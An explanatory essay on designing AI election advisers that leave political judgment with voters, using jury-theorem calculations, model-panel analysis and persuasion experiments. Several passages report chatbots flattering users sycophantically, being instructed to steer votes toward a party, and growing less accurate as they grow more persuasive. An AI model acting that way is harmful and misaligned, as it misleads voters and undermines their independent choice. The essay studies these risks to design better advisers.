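# Designing AI Advisers to Preserve Independent Political Judgment

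## What independent political judgment means and which advisers are meant to protect it

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a citizen consults about candidates, parties, ballot measures or policies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write answers in ordinary language. Millions of Americans turned to chatbots for election information before the November 2026 midterm elections, and some chatbots recommended candidates, as McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). A few companies build most of the models behind these conversations, so a pattern in one model's answers can reach a large part of an electorate at once. Researchers have proposed several designs that would leave political judgment with the voter, but they do not all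 mean the same thing by independence.

California's 2026 ballot carried 14 propositions, and the correspondent David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on it for Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). In an invented example, one measure on that ballot would let cities cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent, and a voter asks a chatbot, "How should I vote on the rent cap?" The reply could take at least five forms.

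| Design | What the voter gets back |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict | "Vote no", with the reason that caps discourage new building |
| Balanced survey of views | The case for the cap (tenants can stay near work and school), the case against it (builders may build less), who holds each view, and no recommendation |
| Socratic dialogue | Questions: whose rents worry you most, those of people who live here now or of people who want to move in? What would change your mind? |
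| Panel of models | Five models' verdicts side by side, three against the cap and two for it, each with its reason |
| Answer fitted to the voter's politics | "You rent, and you have told me that keeping neighbours in place matters most to you, so a yes vote fits" |

Some voters ask for the plain verdict. The New Republic described a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude who to vote for. The other four designs are meant to improve on the plain verdict. A further proposal, which would not be visible in any single reply, is to spread the electorate over many different models, so that each voter still reads one answer but neighbours read different ones. The voting advice application (VAA), an older tool similar to the fitted answer, is an online questionnaire that matches a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates.

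Real conversations mix these forms. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, through an hours-long session with ChatGPT. Early on, ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson answered that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. From then on, he was getting a fitted answer. On immigration, where Johnson leans left, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record in some detail and noted that there was less material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. Such a comparison depends on what the model finds and selects, even when the voter sets the criteria and the model gives no verdict.

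### Three meanings of independence

Voters are statistically independent when one voter's error does not make another's more likely, once we allow for the difficulty of the question. We allow for difficulty because a confusingly worded measure will confuse many people who have never spoken to each other or used the same chatbot. A shared source of error is a different problem. If ten thousand voters ask one model about the rent cap and it gets the exemptions wrong, many of them will make the same mistake.

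An individual voter has independence of reasoning when they reach a view by weighing reasons and could explain and revise it without the adviser. The opposite is deference, which means adopting an adviser's verdict because the adviser gave it. A voter who got every fact from a chatbot still reasons independently if they can tell a neighbour why the cap seemed worth its cost, and would reconsider on learning that it exempts new buildings.

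Freedom from steering means freedom from the influence of whoever built the adviser, which can be deliberate. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* cites a study in which some Canadians and Americans changed their planned votes after talking with chatbots instructed to advocate for a particular party. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud, according to The New Republic.

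Steering can also happen without a plan. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that when developers train a model on people's ratings of sample answers, they can decide which views from the internet it reproduces and which it suppresses. They add that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that an early model reflected the researchers' own preferences and those of the workers who rated its answers. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) warned that chatbots may push voters, without their knowing it, toward parties that don't match their views. It attributed this to muddled facts and biases in the training data, which can arise without anyone intending them.

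Any adviser has to put some argument first, so it may be impossible to avoid steering altogether. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a general argument like this about "nudges", changes in how a choice is framed that alter what people choose without removing any option. He argues that shaping choices is unavoidable because every choice comes in some frame. Koralus (2025) disagrees in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, arguing that for many choices a large class of equivalent frames gives roughly the same results, and that an old city can have a layout without ever having had a planner. The city comparison is weaker for chatbots, because companies design them. The point about equivalent frames applies better, and it suggests a workable test, which is whether a voter with the same concerns would have reached a different conclusion if a different company had built the adviser.

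*LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a paper on people who bring personal questions to language models, raises all three worries: the habit may erode people's capacity for judgment, give providers outsized influence over values, and make decisions more alike. The paper offers these as reasons for concern and does not measure them directly. The worries are also separable, since an adviser can protect one kind of independence while damaging another.

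Everyone in a town might use the same Socratic adviser, whose first question is always how rent caps affect new building. Each voter would think hard and be able to defend the result, but they would all have started from the same consideration, so their mistakes would tend to match, and whoever chose that question would have tilted the vote. The town might instead assign each voter at random to one of fifty unrelated models, with everyone copying the model's verdict and doing no reasoning of their own. No single builder would then reach more than about a fiftieth of the voters, and if the models really did err separately, so would people in different groups.

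A voter could also write the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer as a tenants' union organiser would. The voter then chooses the slant, rather than a company. But the voter may hear only what they already thought, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or balance, makes this more likely. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such users may leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Johnson had noticed the same thing and called ChatGPT a people pleaser.

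### The jury theorem and where it stops

The best-known argument for statistical independence is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct option, and whether one member is right does not affect the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the group becomes more likely to decide correctly as it grows, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

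The votes behave like tosses of a coin with a slight bias toward the truth. A single toss reveals almost nothing, but over many tosses the errors cancel and the bias shows. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, illustrates how quickly accuracy rises with the number of voters. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 62 percent of the time with 250 voters and about 98 percent of the time with 10,000.

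If all 10,000 voters instead copy a chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 51 percent to 70, but the majority's falls from 98 percent to 70 because every vote now depends on the same judgment. This is the main statistical worry about shared advisers, and it applies even when the chatbot is good. If voters copy the chatbot only partly, the majority's accuracy falls somewhere between the two extremes.

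A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes are also correlated when they have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same concepts. A widely used chatbot is another common cause. Real electorates never fully met Condorcet's independence condition, so the fair comparison for an AI adviser is with the newspapers, parties and broadcasters that voters already share.

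Deference does not always destroy statistical independence either. Estlund constructed a case with an opinion leader who is right 80 percent of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time, whether or not the other is right, so the two are independent. Without the deference, they would have been right only 55 percent of the time. The example proves that such cases exist, but it is probably a poor guide to how often they occur. The voters stay independent because two effects cancel. When the leader is wrong, the voters are always right together or wrong together, and when the leader is right, they agree with each other less often than chance would predict. If both voters instead always follow a leader who is right 70 percent of the time, then whenever one is right the other is too, so they are no longer independent.

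All of this applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the rent cap would reduce building over ten years has one, even if it is hard to find. Whether security for present tenants is worth higher rents for newcomers may not, and philosophers dispute whether such questions ever do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem needs only a standard independent of the voting process, which a society's shared moral understanding might supply. It adds that the trouble in politics is often ambiguity, since the question in a presidential election might be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

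On questions of value, the case for independence rests on self-government. A vote gives citizens a share in deciding the rules they will live under. If the adviser settles how much a tenant's security should count against a newcomer's rent, the vote reflects the adviser's weighting, which is a problem even if that weighting is decent. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) take this position in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They write that AI should "inform and enable choices, not make them", and that people must deliberate themselves to get the benefits of deliberation, such as greater empathy and having to justify their views to others. Their argument supports independence of reasoning and freedom from steering. It gives much less support to statistical independence, because it is not a problem if citizens reflect for themselves and then mostly agree about what matters.

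The obvious objection is the effort involved. Few people can reason their way through 14 propositions, and voters have always relied on parties, unions and friends. Good information about candidates takes some prior knowledge to find and use, as Tech Policy Press points out, while a chatbot will answer almost any question at the level the voter needs. Koralus warns that people who refuse such help may be overwhelmed by complexity, while those who accept it may end up with priorities that are no longer their own. Koralus proposes an adviser that asks good questions while keeping the complexity manageable. The case for it is philosophical, and only experiments can show whether voters have the patience for it.

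### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Much of the technical work on balanced advisers uses definitions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. The rent cap shows how different these are in practice.

Under Overton pluralism, a model's answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, an Overton-pluralistic model outputs all of *W(x)* and nothing else. For the rent cap, the reply would give the tenants' case, the builders'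 case and any other position with real support, perhaps that the state should subsidise rents instead. The window is hard to draw, and a badly drawn one leads to false balance, where a fringe claim gets the same standing as a well-supported one. As one remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models were poor at this in 2024.

Steerable pluralism means that a model answers from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as a political philosophy. The answer must be consistent with that perspective or follow from it. A voter could ask what a free-market libertarian would make of the rent cap, then ask again for a democratic socialist. The answer fitted to the voter's own politics uses the same ability, with the voter's perspective as the one specified. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective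 defined too broadly turns into a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, when it is asked the same question many times, occur in the same proportions as the views of a chosen population. If 55 percent of Californians favoured the cap, about 55 of every 100 replies would favour it and 45 would not. Sorensen and colleagues had in mind uses such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. Using it to advise voters would give statistical independence some protection, because voters across the state would not all receive the same verdict from one company. But it would not protect independence of reasoning, because each voter would read only one side, chosen by chance. Somebody would also have to choose the population. The paper presents evidence that the standard methods for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant may reduce this kind of pluralism.

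### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model shows what follows from stated assumptions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61 percent of cases. A divided panel can therefore be a good one, but the calculation doesn't show how a voter will react to the division. Researchers can also test an AI model by asking it many questions and scoring the replies, which shows what voters would read but not what they would do with it. Experiments that assign people to advisers at random can show that an adviser caused a change in whatever the researchers measured. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, had California voters use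 either a chatbot or a digital voter guide to answer questions about the November 2024 ballot initiatives. Those with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions, but voters who gain knowledge may become either more or less deferential. Field studies follow real voters in real elections, usually without random assignment. Since VAAs attract educated and politically interested people, as Tech Policy Press notes, their users may have differed from other voters before using one. Surveys can count the people who consult an adviser and record whether they like or trust it, but a voter who has stopped thinking about the ballot may still be satisfied. Some projects combine methods. For the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, researchers asked people in the UK whether they used AI to find out about politics, and separately tested how such use affected their knowledge.

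## Formal models of voters who share advisers

Condorcet's theorem makes it possible to calculate what an electorate loses when its members share an adviser. Take an odd number n of voters who err separately and are each right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = m to h = n

Here m = (n + 1)/2 is the smallest possible majority, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly h voters are right. With three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time, the sum is 20/27, or 74 percent. Estlund points out in a step-by-step proof that the formula relies on independence only where it multiplies the voters' separate probabilities.

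Suppose 1,001 Californians vote on the rent cap, and their votes depend on a factual question, such as whether the cap would reduce construction. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### Effective votes

The correlation ρ between two voters is 0 when one being right has no bearing on whether the other is, and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. If every pair of voters has the same correlation, the share of votes that are correct varies as much from question to question as it would in a smaller group of independent voters. The size of that smaller group is the effective number of votes:

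effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, uses the effective number of votes to estimate how often a correlated majority will be right. With ρ = 0.05, 1,001 voters amount to about 20 effective votes, and the paper's approximation puts the majority's accuracy at about 67 percent. Even a million voters would amount to only about 20, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

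A correlation of 0.05 is hard for voters to notice. Two voters who are each right 55 percent of the time agree on 50.5 percent of questions if they are independent, and on 53 percent if their votes have this correlation.

### One adviser among 1,001 voters

Now suppose each voter follows the same AI adviser with probability 0.3 and otherwise votes on their own judgment. The adviser is right with probability 0.8. When it is right, the expected share of correct votes is 68.5 percent, which includes the 30 percent of voters who follow it and 55 percent of the rest. When it is wrong, the expected share is only 38.5 percent. With 1,001 voters, random variation almost never changes which side wins, so the majority is right when the adviser is right, which is 80 percent of the time. Meanwhile, each voter's own accuracy rises from 55 percent to 62.5 percent.

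Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derived a formula that turns this kind of deference into a correlation:

ρ = π² · a(1 − a) / [μ(1 − μ)]

where π is the probability of following the adviser, a is the adviser's accuracy, and μ is the voters' accuracy once they have the adviser. In the example ρ is about 0.061, which leaves about 16 effective votes. The approximation used above would then predict a majority accuracy of 85 percent, which is too high. It assumes that the share of correct votes clusters around one average, whereas here the share is near either 68.5 percent or 38.5. So effective votes are a useful summary of dependence, but they can understate the harm from a single dominant adviser.

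The adviser can decide the result with far less than 30 percent deference. When it is wrong, the remaining voters can still outvote its followers as long as (1 − π) × 0.55 is more than one half, which means π below about 9 percent. As deference rises past this threshold, the majority's accuracy would fall abruptly in a very large electorate. With 1,001 voters it falls gradually, from about 98 percent at 5 percent deference to about 90 percent at 9 percent and about 80 percent at 15 percent.

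Karge credits Spiekermann and Goodin's *Courts of many minds* (2012) with finding the threshold for opinion leaders whose accuracy differs from the voters'. Karge's own version also covers votes with more than two options. It guarantees success in large electorates if π is below Δ/(Δ + 1), where Δ is the right option's lead over its strongest rival among voters judging for themselves. In the example, the lead is 55 percent minus 45 percent, or 0.10, so the threshold is again 9 percent.

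That threshold does not depend on the adviser's accuracy, or even on whether the question has a correct answer. If 55 percent of voters would otherwise support the rent cap, and a company's chatbot persuades its followers to oppose it, the cap fails once more than about 9 percent of voters follow the chatbot. In a close contest, a small group of deferential users can therefore be enough to let an adviser steer the result.

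### The other designs in the same electorate

In every row of the table, 30 percent of voters use an adviser, and only what they get from the adviser changes. Single models are right 80 percent of the time unless the row lists a different figure.

| What the 30 percent receive | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adviser | 55% | over 99.9% |
| One shared verdict | 62.5% | 80% |
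| Verdicts from two models, half the users each, separate errors | 62.5% | 96% |
| The same two models, errors correlated at 0.6 | 62.5% | 86% |
| One panel of five models with separate errors; users follow its majority | 67% | 94% |
| A separately drawn answer, right 55% of the time | 55% | over 99.9% |
| Arguments or questions without a verdict, modest influence | 56% | 98% |

Using two models helps because one can be wrong without deciding the vote. If 15 percent of voters follow each model and one model is wrong, 53.5 percent of the electorate still votes correctly, which is usually enough to win. The majority is reliably wrong only when both models are wrong. This happens on 4 percent of questions if their errors are independent, but on 13.6 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

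Correlation also limits how much adding more models can help. Suppose that all the models give the same answer on 60 percent of questions, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages, and err independently on the other 40 percent. Any two models then have a correlation of 0.6. Spreading the users over ten such models brings the majority's accuracy to about 88 percent, and adding more barely improves it. Ten models that always erred independently would bring it above 99 percent. The gain from using many models therefore depends on how different their mistakes are. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine AI judges supplied only about two effective votes.

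A panel gives each user better advice, since the majority of five separate models is right 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for any one of them. But if every user follows the majority of the same panel, the electorate is again relying on a single adviser, though a better one. Assigning a fifth of the users to each model would give each user worse advice, but the electorate's majority would be right about 97 percent of the time, slightly more often than the panel.

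The separately drawn answers represent distributional pluralism in a population where 55 percent of people have the right answer. Following such a model is like asking a random fellow citizen how to vote. It restores voters' independence but teaches them nothing.

Making the draws more accurate, so that each reply was right 80 percent of the time, would give the electorate both benefits only if 80 of every 100 replies were right *on each question*. A model can also be 80 percent accurate by always answering 80 of 100 questions correctly and always getting the other 20 wrong. Drawing a fresh reply for each voter would then give every voter the same answer, and the majority would be right 80 percent of the time, as it was with a shared verdict.

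An adviser that fits its answers to each voter's politics could produce almost any of the results in the table. If it sycophantically repeats whatever each user already thought, the votes stay as independent as they were and the majority is right over 99.9 percent of the time, so a useless adviser can pass this test. If it gives all renters one answer and all owners another, the two groups behave like the followers of two models.

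### Shared arguments without a shared verdict

Advisers that give balanced surveys or work in Socratic mode leave users nothing to copy, but their users' errors can still be correlated because a common cause can influence their opinions. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who think better of a defendant when the weather is sunny. If the defendant is guilty and the sun is out, many jurors will be too lenient together.

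Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2011) gives an example closer to politics. Economic advisers in 2007 could all be wrong together because they shared theoretical assumptions and evidence, including bank balance sheets that looked safe. A Socratic chatbot's opening question and a balanced survey's list of arguments are common causes of the same kind.

Suppose that on 80 percent of questions the adviser's choice of arguments is helpful, and its users then judge correctly 60 percent of the time. On the other 20 percent it omits something important, such as an exemption for new buildings, and they judge correctly 45 percent of the time. On average, users are right 57 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent without the adviser. If 30 percent of the 1,001 voters use it, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, much better than with a shared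 verdict. Withholding the verdict weakens the adviser's influence on each user, but if all the voters use it, the majority is right only about 80 percent of the time, because the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the choice of arguments misleads.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem for voters whose votes have common causes, such as a shared adviser. They treat votes as independent only once the right answer and all the common causes, including the available evidence, are held fixed. They call a problem easy if voters facing it are more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they are more likely to be wrong. In the simplest version, each voter is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, so it approaches certainty only if all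 of them are.

Large groups can even do worse than small ones. In an example from the 2011 talk, experts are right 99 percent of the time on the easy half of the problems and 49 percent of the time on the harder half, so an individual expert is right 74 percent of the time overall. A small group is right about 75 percent of the time, but a very large one is right only about 50 percent of the time, because its majority is almost always wrong on the harder half.

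If shared influences are unavoidable, an adviser should focus on providing shared material that turns hard questions into easy ones, rather than on isolating voters from each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend education and deliberation on similar grounds, although the classical theorem makes both look unnecessary or even harmful. A balanced survey that mentions the overlooked exemption would still correlate its readers' votes, but the majority would be right more often.

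### When following an adviser leaves votes independent

Estlund's argument seems to solve this problem, since it shows that deference to an opinion leader is compatible with independence. In one of the paper's examples, 10,000 voters belong to 20 factions, each with its own leader. If these voters met Estlund's conditions, the effective number of votes would be at least 9,980, but it could fall toward 20 if deference destroyed independence within the factions.

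The conditions for independence are demanding. Estlund imagines a reader who votes with the *New York Times* editorials 7 times out of 10. Independence fails if the reader picks the three disagreements no better than at random, so the reader has to know enough about where the paper tends to be wrong. When leaders and voters are both right more often than not, Estlund's rule is that voters must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. The voters in the running example fall short, because they agree with the adviser on about 67 percent of questions but are right on only 62.5 percent.

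Even when voters satisfy the rule, their votes can be correlated. If they consult a chatbot privately, their votes are independent of one another once its verdict is fixed. Karge derives from this that the covariance between any two votes is π² · a(1 − a), however skilled the voters are. This is above zero whenever people follow a fallible adviser to any degree. An infallible adviser would create no correlation between errors, as Estlund also noted.

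Estlund offered a second numerical example to show that deferring voters could be independent overall, and also within both the cases where the leader is right and those where the leader is wrong. In the example, however, the voters are not quite independent when the leader is wrong. Each is then right half the time, so independence would make both right 25 percent of the time, but the table implies 23.75 percent. This small negative correlation exactly offsets the positive one that deference creates. Estlund is correct that deference and independence can coexist, but something has to cause this negative correlation, and it is hard to see what would do so among thousands of people using the same chatbot at home.

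### Panels that disagree

A panel of models that shows all its verdicts gives the user two things, a majority and a degree of disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues studied how these change as the panel grows. In their basic model, K advisers answer a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each adviser is right with probability p, which is above one half, and they err separately. The authors define visible dissent as a split with at least two advisers on each side, since one lone dissenter could be a single adviser's slip. Writing q for 1 − p, the probability of visible dissent with four or more advisers is

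1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink toward zero as K grows, so a large enough panel of imperfect advisers almost always splits. Its majority also becomes almost certain to be right.

Which of the two happens faster depends on p. In large panels, each added adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). These factors are equal when p is 4/5. When p is at least 4/5, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split at every panel size. When p is lower, splits eventually become more likely, first at 6 advisers when p is 0.6, at 14 when p is 0.7, and at 32 when p is 0.75.

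A panel can remain reliable past the crossover because its advisers can split while the majority is right. With 14 advisers at 70 percent accuracy, the panel splits about 95 percent of the time, its majority is right about 94 percent of the time, and on 89 percent of questions it is both split and right. Adding advisers beyond the crossover still makes the majority more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues propose the crossover as a reference point for testing ways to display disagreement, but leave open whether users behave differently around it.

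How much a voter should trust the majority depends on its margin. Each additional vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/q, where p is the chance that an adviser is right and q is the chance that it is wrong. When advisers with 70 percent accuracy split 8–6, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, down from the 94 percent expected before the votes came in. A panel of five models with 80 percent accuracy splits 3–2 on about a quarter of questions. In those cases the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as one model alone, so a voter who sees that split is right to become less confident in the panel.

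Agreement can be more misleading than disagreement if the advisers share errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers with 70 percent accuracy whose errors had a common component. As the correlation in that component rose from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.5, the rate of visible splits fell from 95 percent to 82.5 and then 63. The rate of unanimous wrong answers rose from about one question in 20 million to one in 2,000 and then one in 66. A panel that splits less often than its accuracy predicts may therefore have correlated errors, although easy questions can produce the same pattern.

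Correlated errors can make a majority slightly more accurate, as an example from Sasahara and colleagues shows. All three advisers are right on half of the questions, exactly two are right on 30 percent, and none is right on the remaining 20 percent. Each adviser is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are strongly correlated, yet the majority is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for independent advisers. How the errors are arranged can matter as much as their average correlation.

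### Assumptions about the voters

The running example makes a shared adviser look harmful mainly because its voters do very well without one. If each voter were right 51 percent of the time instead of 55, an independent majority of 1,001 would be right about 74 percent of the time, and the shared adviser would raise that to 80. If a misleading campaign had pushed each voter down to 45 percent, the majority would almost never be right, and the same adviser would still raise it to 80 percent, as long as the campaign had not misled the adviser too. Nobody knows how accurate individual voters are on a given ballot measure, and their accuracy probably varies by measure.

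The same problem arises for panels when accuracy is averaged across questions. Sasahara and colleagues compared two sets of questions on which 14 advisers have an average accuracy of 70 percent. If all the questions are equally hard, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If accuracy is 51 percent on half of the questions and the rest are easy, the majority is right only 76 percent of the time. A model's average benchmark score is therefore not enough to decide how far to trust a panel on the rent cap.

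The models also take the rate of deference as given. Real voters may follow a chatbot on an obscure judicial race but ignore it on abortion, check its claims when the stakes seem high, or defer more after it has been right a few times. They also talk to each other, which can spread errors or catch them. The equations leave out the possibility that disagreement within a panel might make people think harder or give up.

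Like the jury theorem itself, most of these results apply only to questions with a correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues exclude questions about whether a policy is fair, and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. The models also do not represent independent reasoning. A voter who copies a correct verdict counts the same as one who works out the answer and could defend it to a neighbour.

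## Ways to measure whether an adviser leaves judgment independent

The calculations above assume a rate of deference and a correlation between voters' errors. For real advisers, researchers have to measure both, and also test whether voters can still reason without the adviser. The most common measurement is how far opinions move after a conversation, but careful thought can move an opinion as far as copying can.

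### Opinion change and the size of deliberate persuasion

In the simplest experiment, people rate their support for the rent cap from 0 to 100, talk to an adviser and rate it again. Some would give a different number the second time even without the adviser, because they had thought more about the cap or had picked the first number carelessly. Researchers therefore add a control group that answers the same questions without discussing the cap with an adviser. If average support rises by 6 points among the adviser's users and by 1 point in the control group, the adviser's effect is 5 points.

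Those 5 points might come from voters who learned about an exemption and reconsidered, or from voters who just followed the adviser's recommendation. An average also hides changes that cancel out. If an adviser moves renters up by 10 points and an equal number of owners down by 10, the average change is zero. A sycophantic adviser may change nobody's position but make everyone more certain of what they already thought.

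A large shift in one direction is still a reason to look closer, and experiments with chatbots that were trying to persuade people give an idea of what counts as large. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the US, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025, or argued over a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in the UK, in three experiments with more than 91,000 conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides a benchmark for newer models, with 19,145 participants, seven models and two issues: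 a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Candidate preference after a pro-Trump or a pro-Harris chatbot | 2.9 points out of 100 |
| The same, Canada | Candidate preference after a pro-Poilievre or a pro-Carney chatbot | 10.0 points |
| The same, Poland | Candidate preference after a pro-Nawrocki or a pro-Trzaskowski chatbot | 9.9 points |
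| The same, Massachusetts | Support for the measure after a chatbot argued for or against it, among people without extreme views | 22.7 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a political statement after talking to GPT-4o (March 2025 version), or after no persuasive conversation | 11.8 points out of 100 |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Share of people supporting a policy after a chatbot argued against their view, or after a placebo | 11.8 percentage points (Grok 4) to 18.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

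These numbers measure slightly different things. Lin and colleagues' figures in the table are gaps between the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so if both were equally persuasive, each shifted people's views by about half the gap. The British figure is the whole effect of one chatbot. Chen and colleagues counted people who switched between supporting a policy and not supporting it, so a small change of opinion near the middle could count as a full conversion.

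Survey experiments probably also exaggerate what would happen in an election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Yet when Chen and colleagues showed people a short campaign video in favour of in-state tuition, support rose by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 points for the chatbots. Expressing support for a policy minutes after hearing the case for it is much easier than changing a vote. However, participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), while a voter who asks a chatbot for neutral help has less reason to be on guard.

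Some of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference in the US lasted over a month. They based this estimate on the link between each person's immediate and later change. When they directly compared the two groups at follow-up, the effect was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

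Measured against these results, a supposedly balanced adviser that moved average support for the rent cap by 10 points would have about as much influence as a chatbot built only to persuade. Its designers would need to explain the shift, perhaps by pointing to a fact that most voters had missed.

Even deliberate persuasion can work partly through reasons. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. People were apparently responding to what looked like evidence, but some of it was false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A voter can therefore weigh a chatbot's evidence carefully and still be misled.

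### The spread of opinions

If an adviser makes people think alike, their opinions might bunch together. Researchers usually check this with the standard deviation, which measures how far opinions typically lie from their average. In very small groups, they can also use the average distance between pairs of opinions, or the range from lowest to highest.

All three measures miss a shift that everyone shares. Suppose five voters rate the rent cap at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and an adviser's mistake raises every rating by one point. The ratings become 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which are as spread out as before, although all five voters have made the same error. The spread can grow under a shared influence if an adviser pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned. The spread can also shrink for a good reason, such as voters learning that a frightening claim about the cap was false.

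Simulated voters bunch too easily to be a good test for bunching, though they would be cheap to use. *DEBATE* (2025) compared discussions among four people with discussions among four language models role-playing people. In a subset of 39 groups, the average distance between private opinions hardly changed among the people (it rose by 0.02) but fell by 0.44 among the models.

### Correlation among users of one adviser

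A more direct measure is whether two people who use the same adviser agree more often than two people who don't. Suppose researchers randomly assign voters to two models, half to each, and 40 percent of the first model's users support the rent cap, compared with 60 percent of the second's.

Overall support is 50 percent, so the variance of a single yes-or-no choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share is 0.1 away from the overall share, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The correlation within groups is the second number divided by the first:

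0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04

Two users agree 52 percent of the time if they use the same model and 48 percent if they use different models. If one of these models, picked at random, advised the whole electorate, a correlation of 0.04 between votes would leave the electorate with at most 25 effective votes.

Nobody could calculate the correlation in that electorate either. If everyone uses the second model, 60 percent support the cap, and researchers have no second group from which to learn that support might have been 40 percent. They need some voters who use no adviser. If 50 percent of those voters support the cap, the model has added 10 percentage points.

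Errors are correlated when this gap varies across questions, so that the model's users do better than other voters on some and worse on others. A gap on one question is not by itself evidence of this, because an adviser that raised accuracy by 10 points on every factual question would be helping. If half the non-users are right on every question, and the model's users are 10 points above them on half the questions and 10 below on the rest, the correlation is again 0.04. Measuring the correlation properly therefore takes many questions as well as many voters. Comparing users with non-users on each question also allows for its difficulty, as the definition of statistical independence requires.

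Random assignment matters because people who choose Grok may differ politically from people who choose Claude. The groups also have to be large enough to reveal small differences. If support is 45 percent among one model's users and 55 percent among the other's, the correlation is only 0.01, but that would still limit an electorate advised by one such model to 100 effective votes. Researchers would need about 390 users of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference on a single question.

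A correlation shows that people's views changed together, but not why. People who read the same excellent explanation tend to agree, whether they followed its reasoning or just copied its conclusion.

### Switching toward wrong advice

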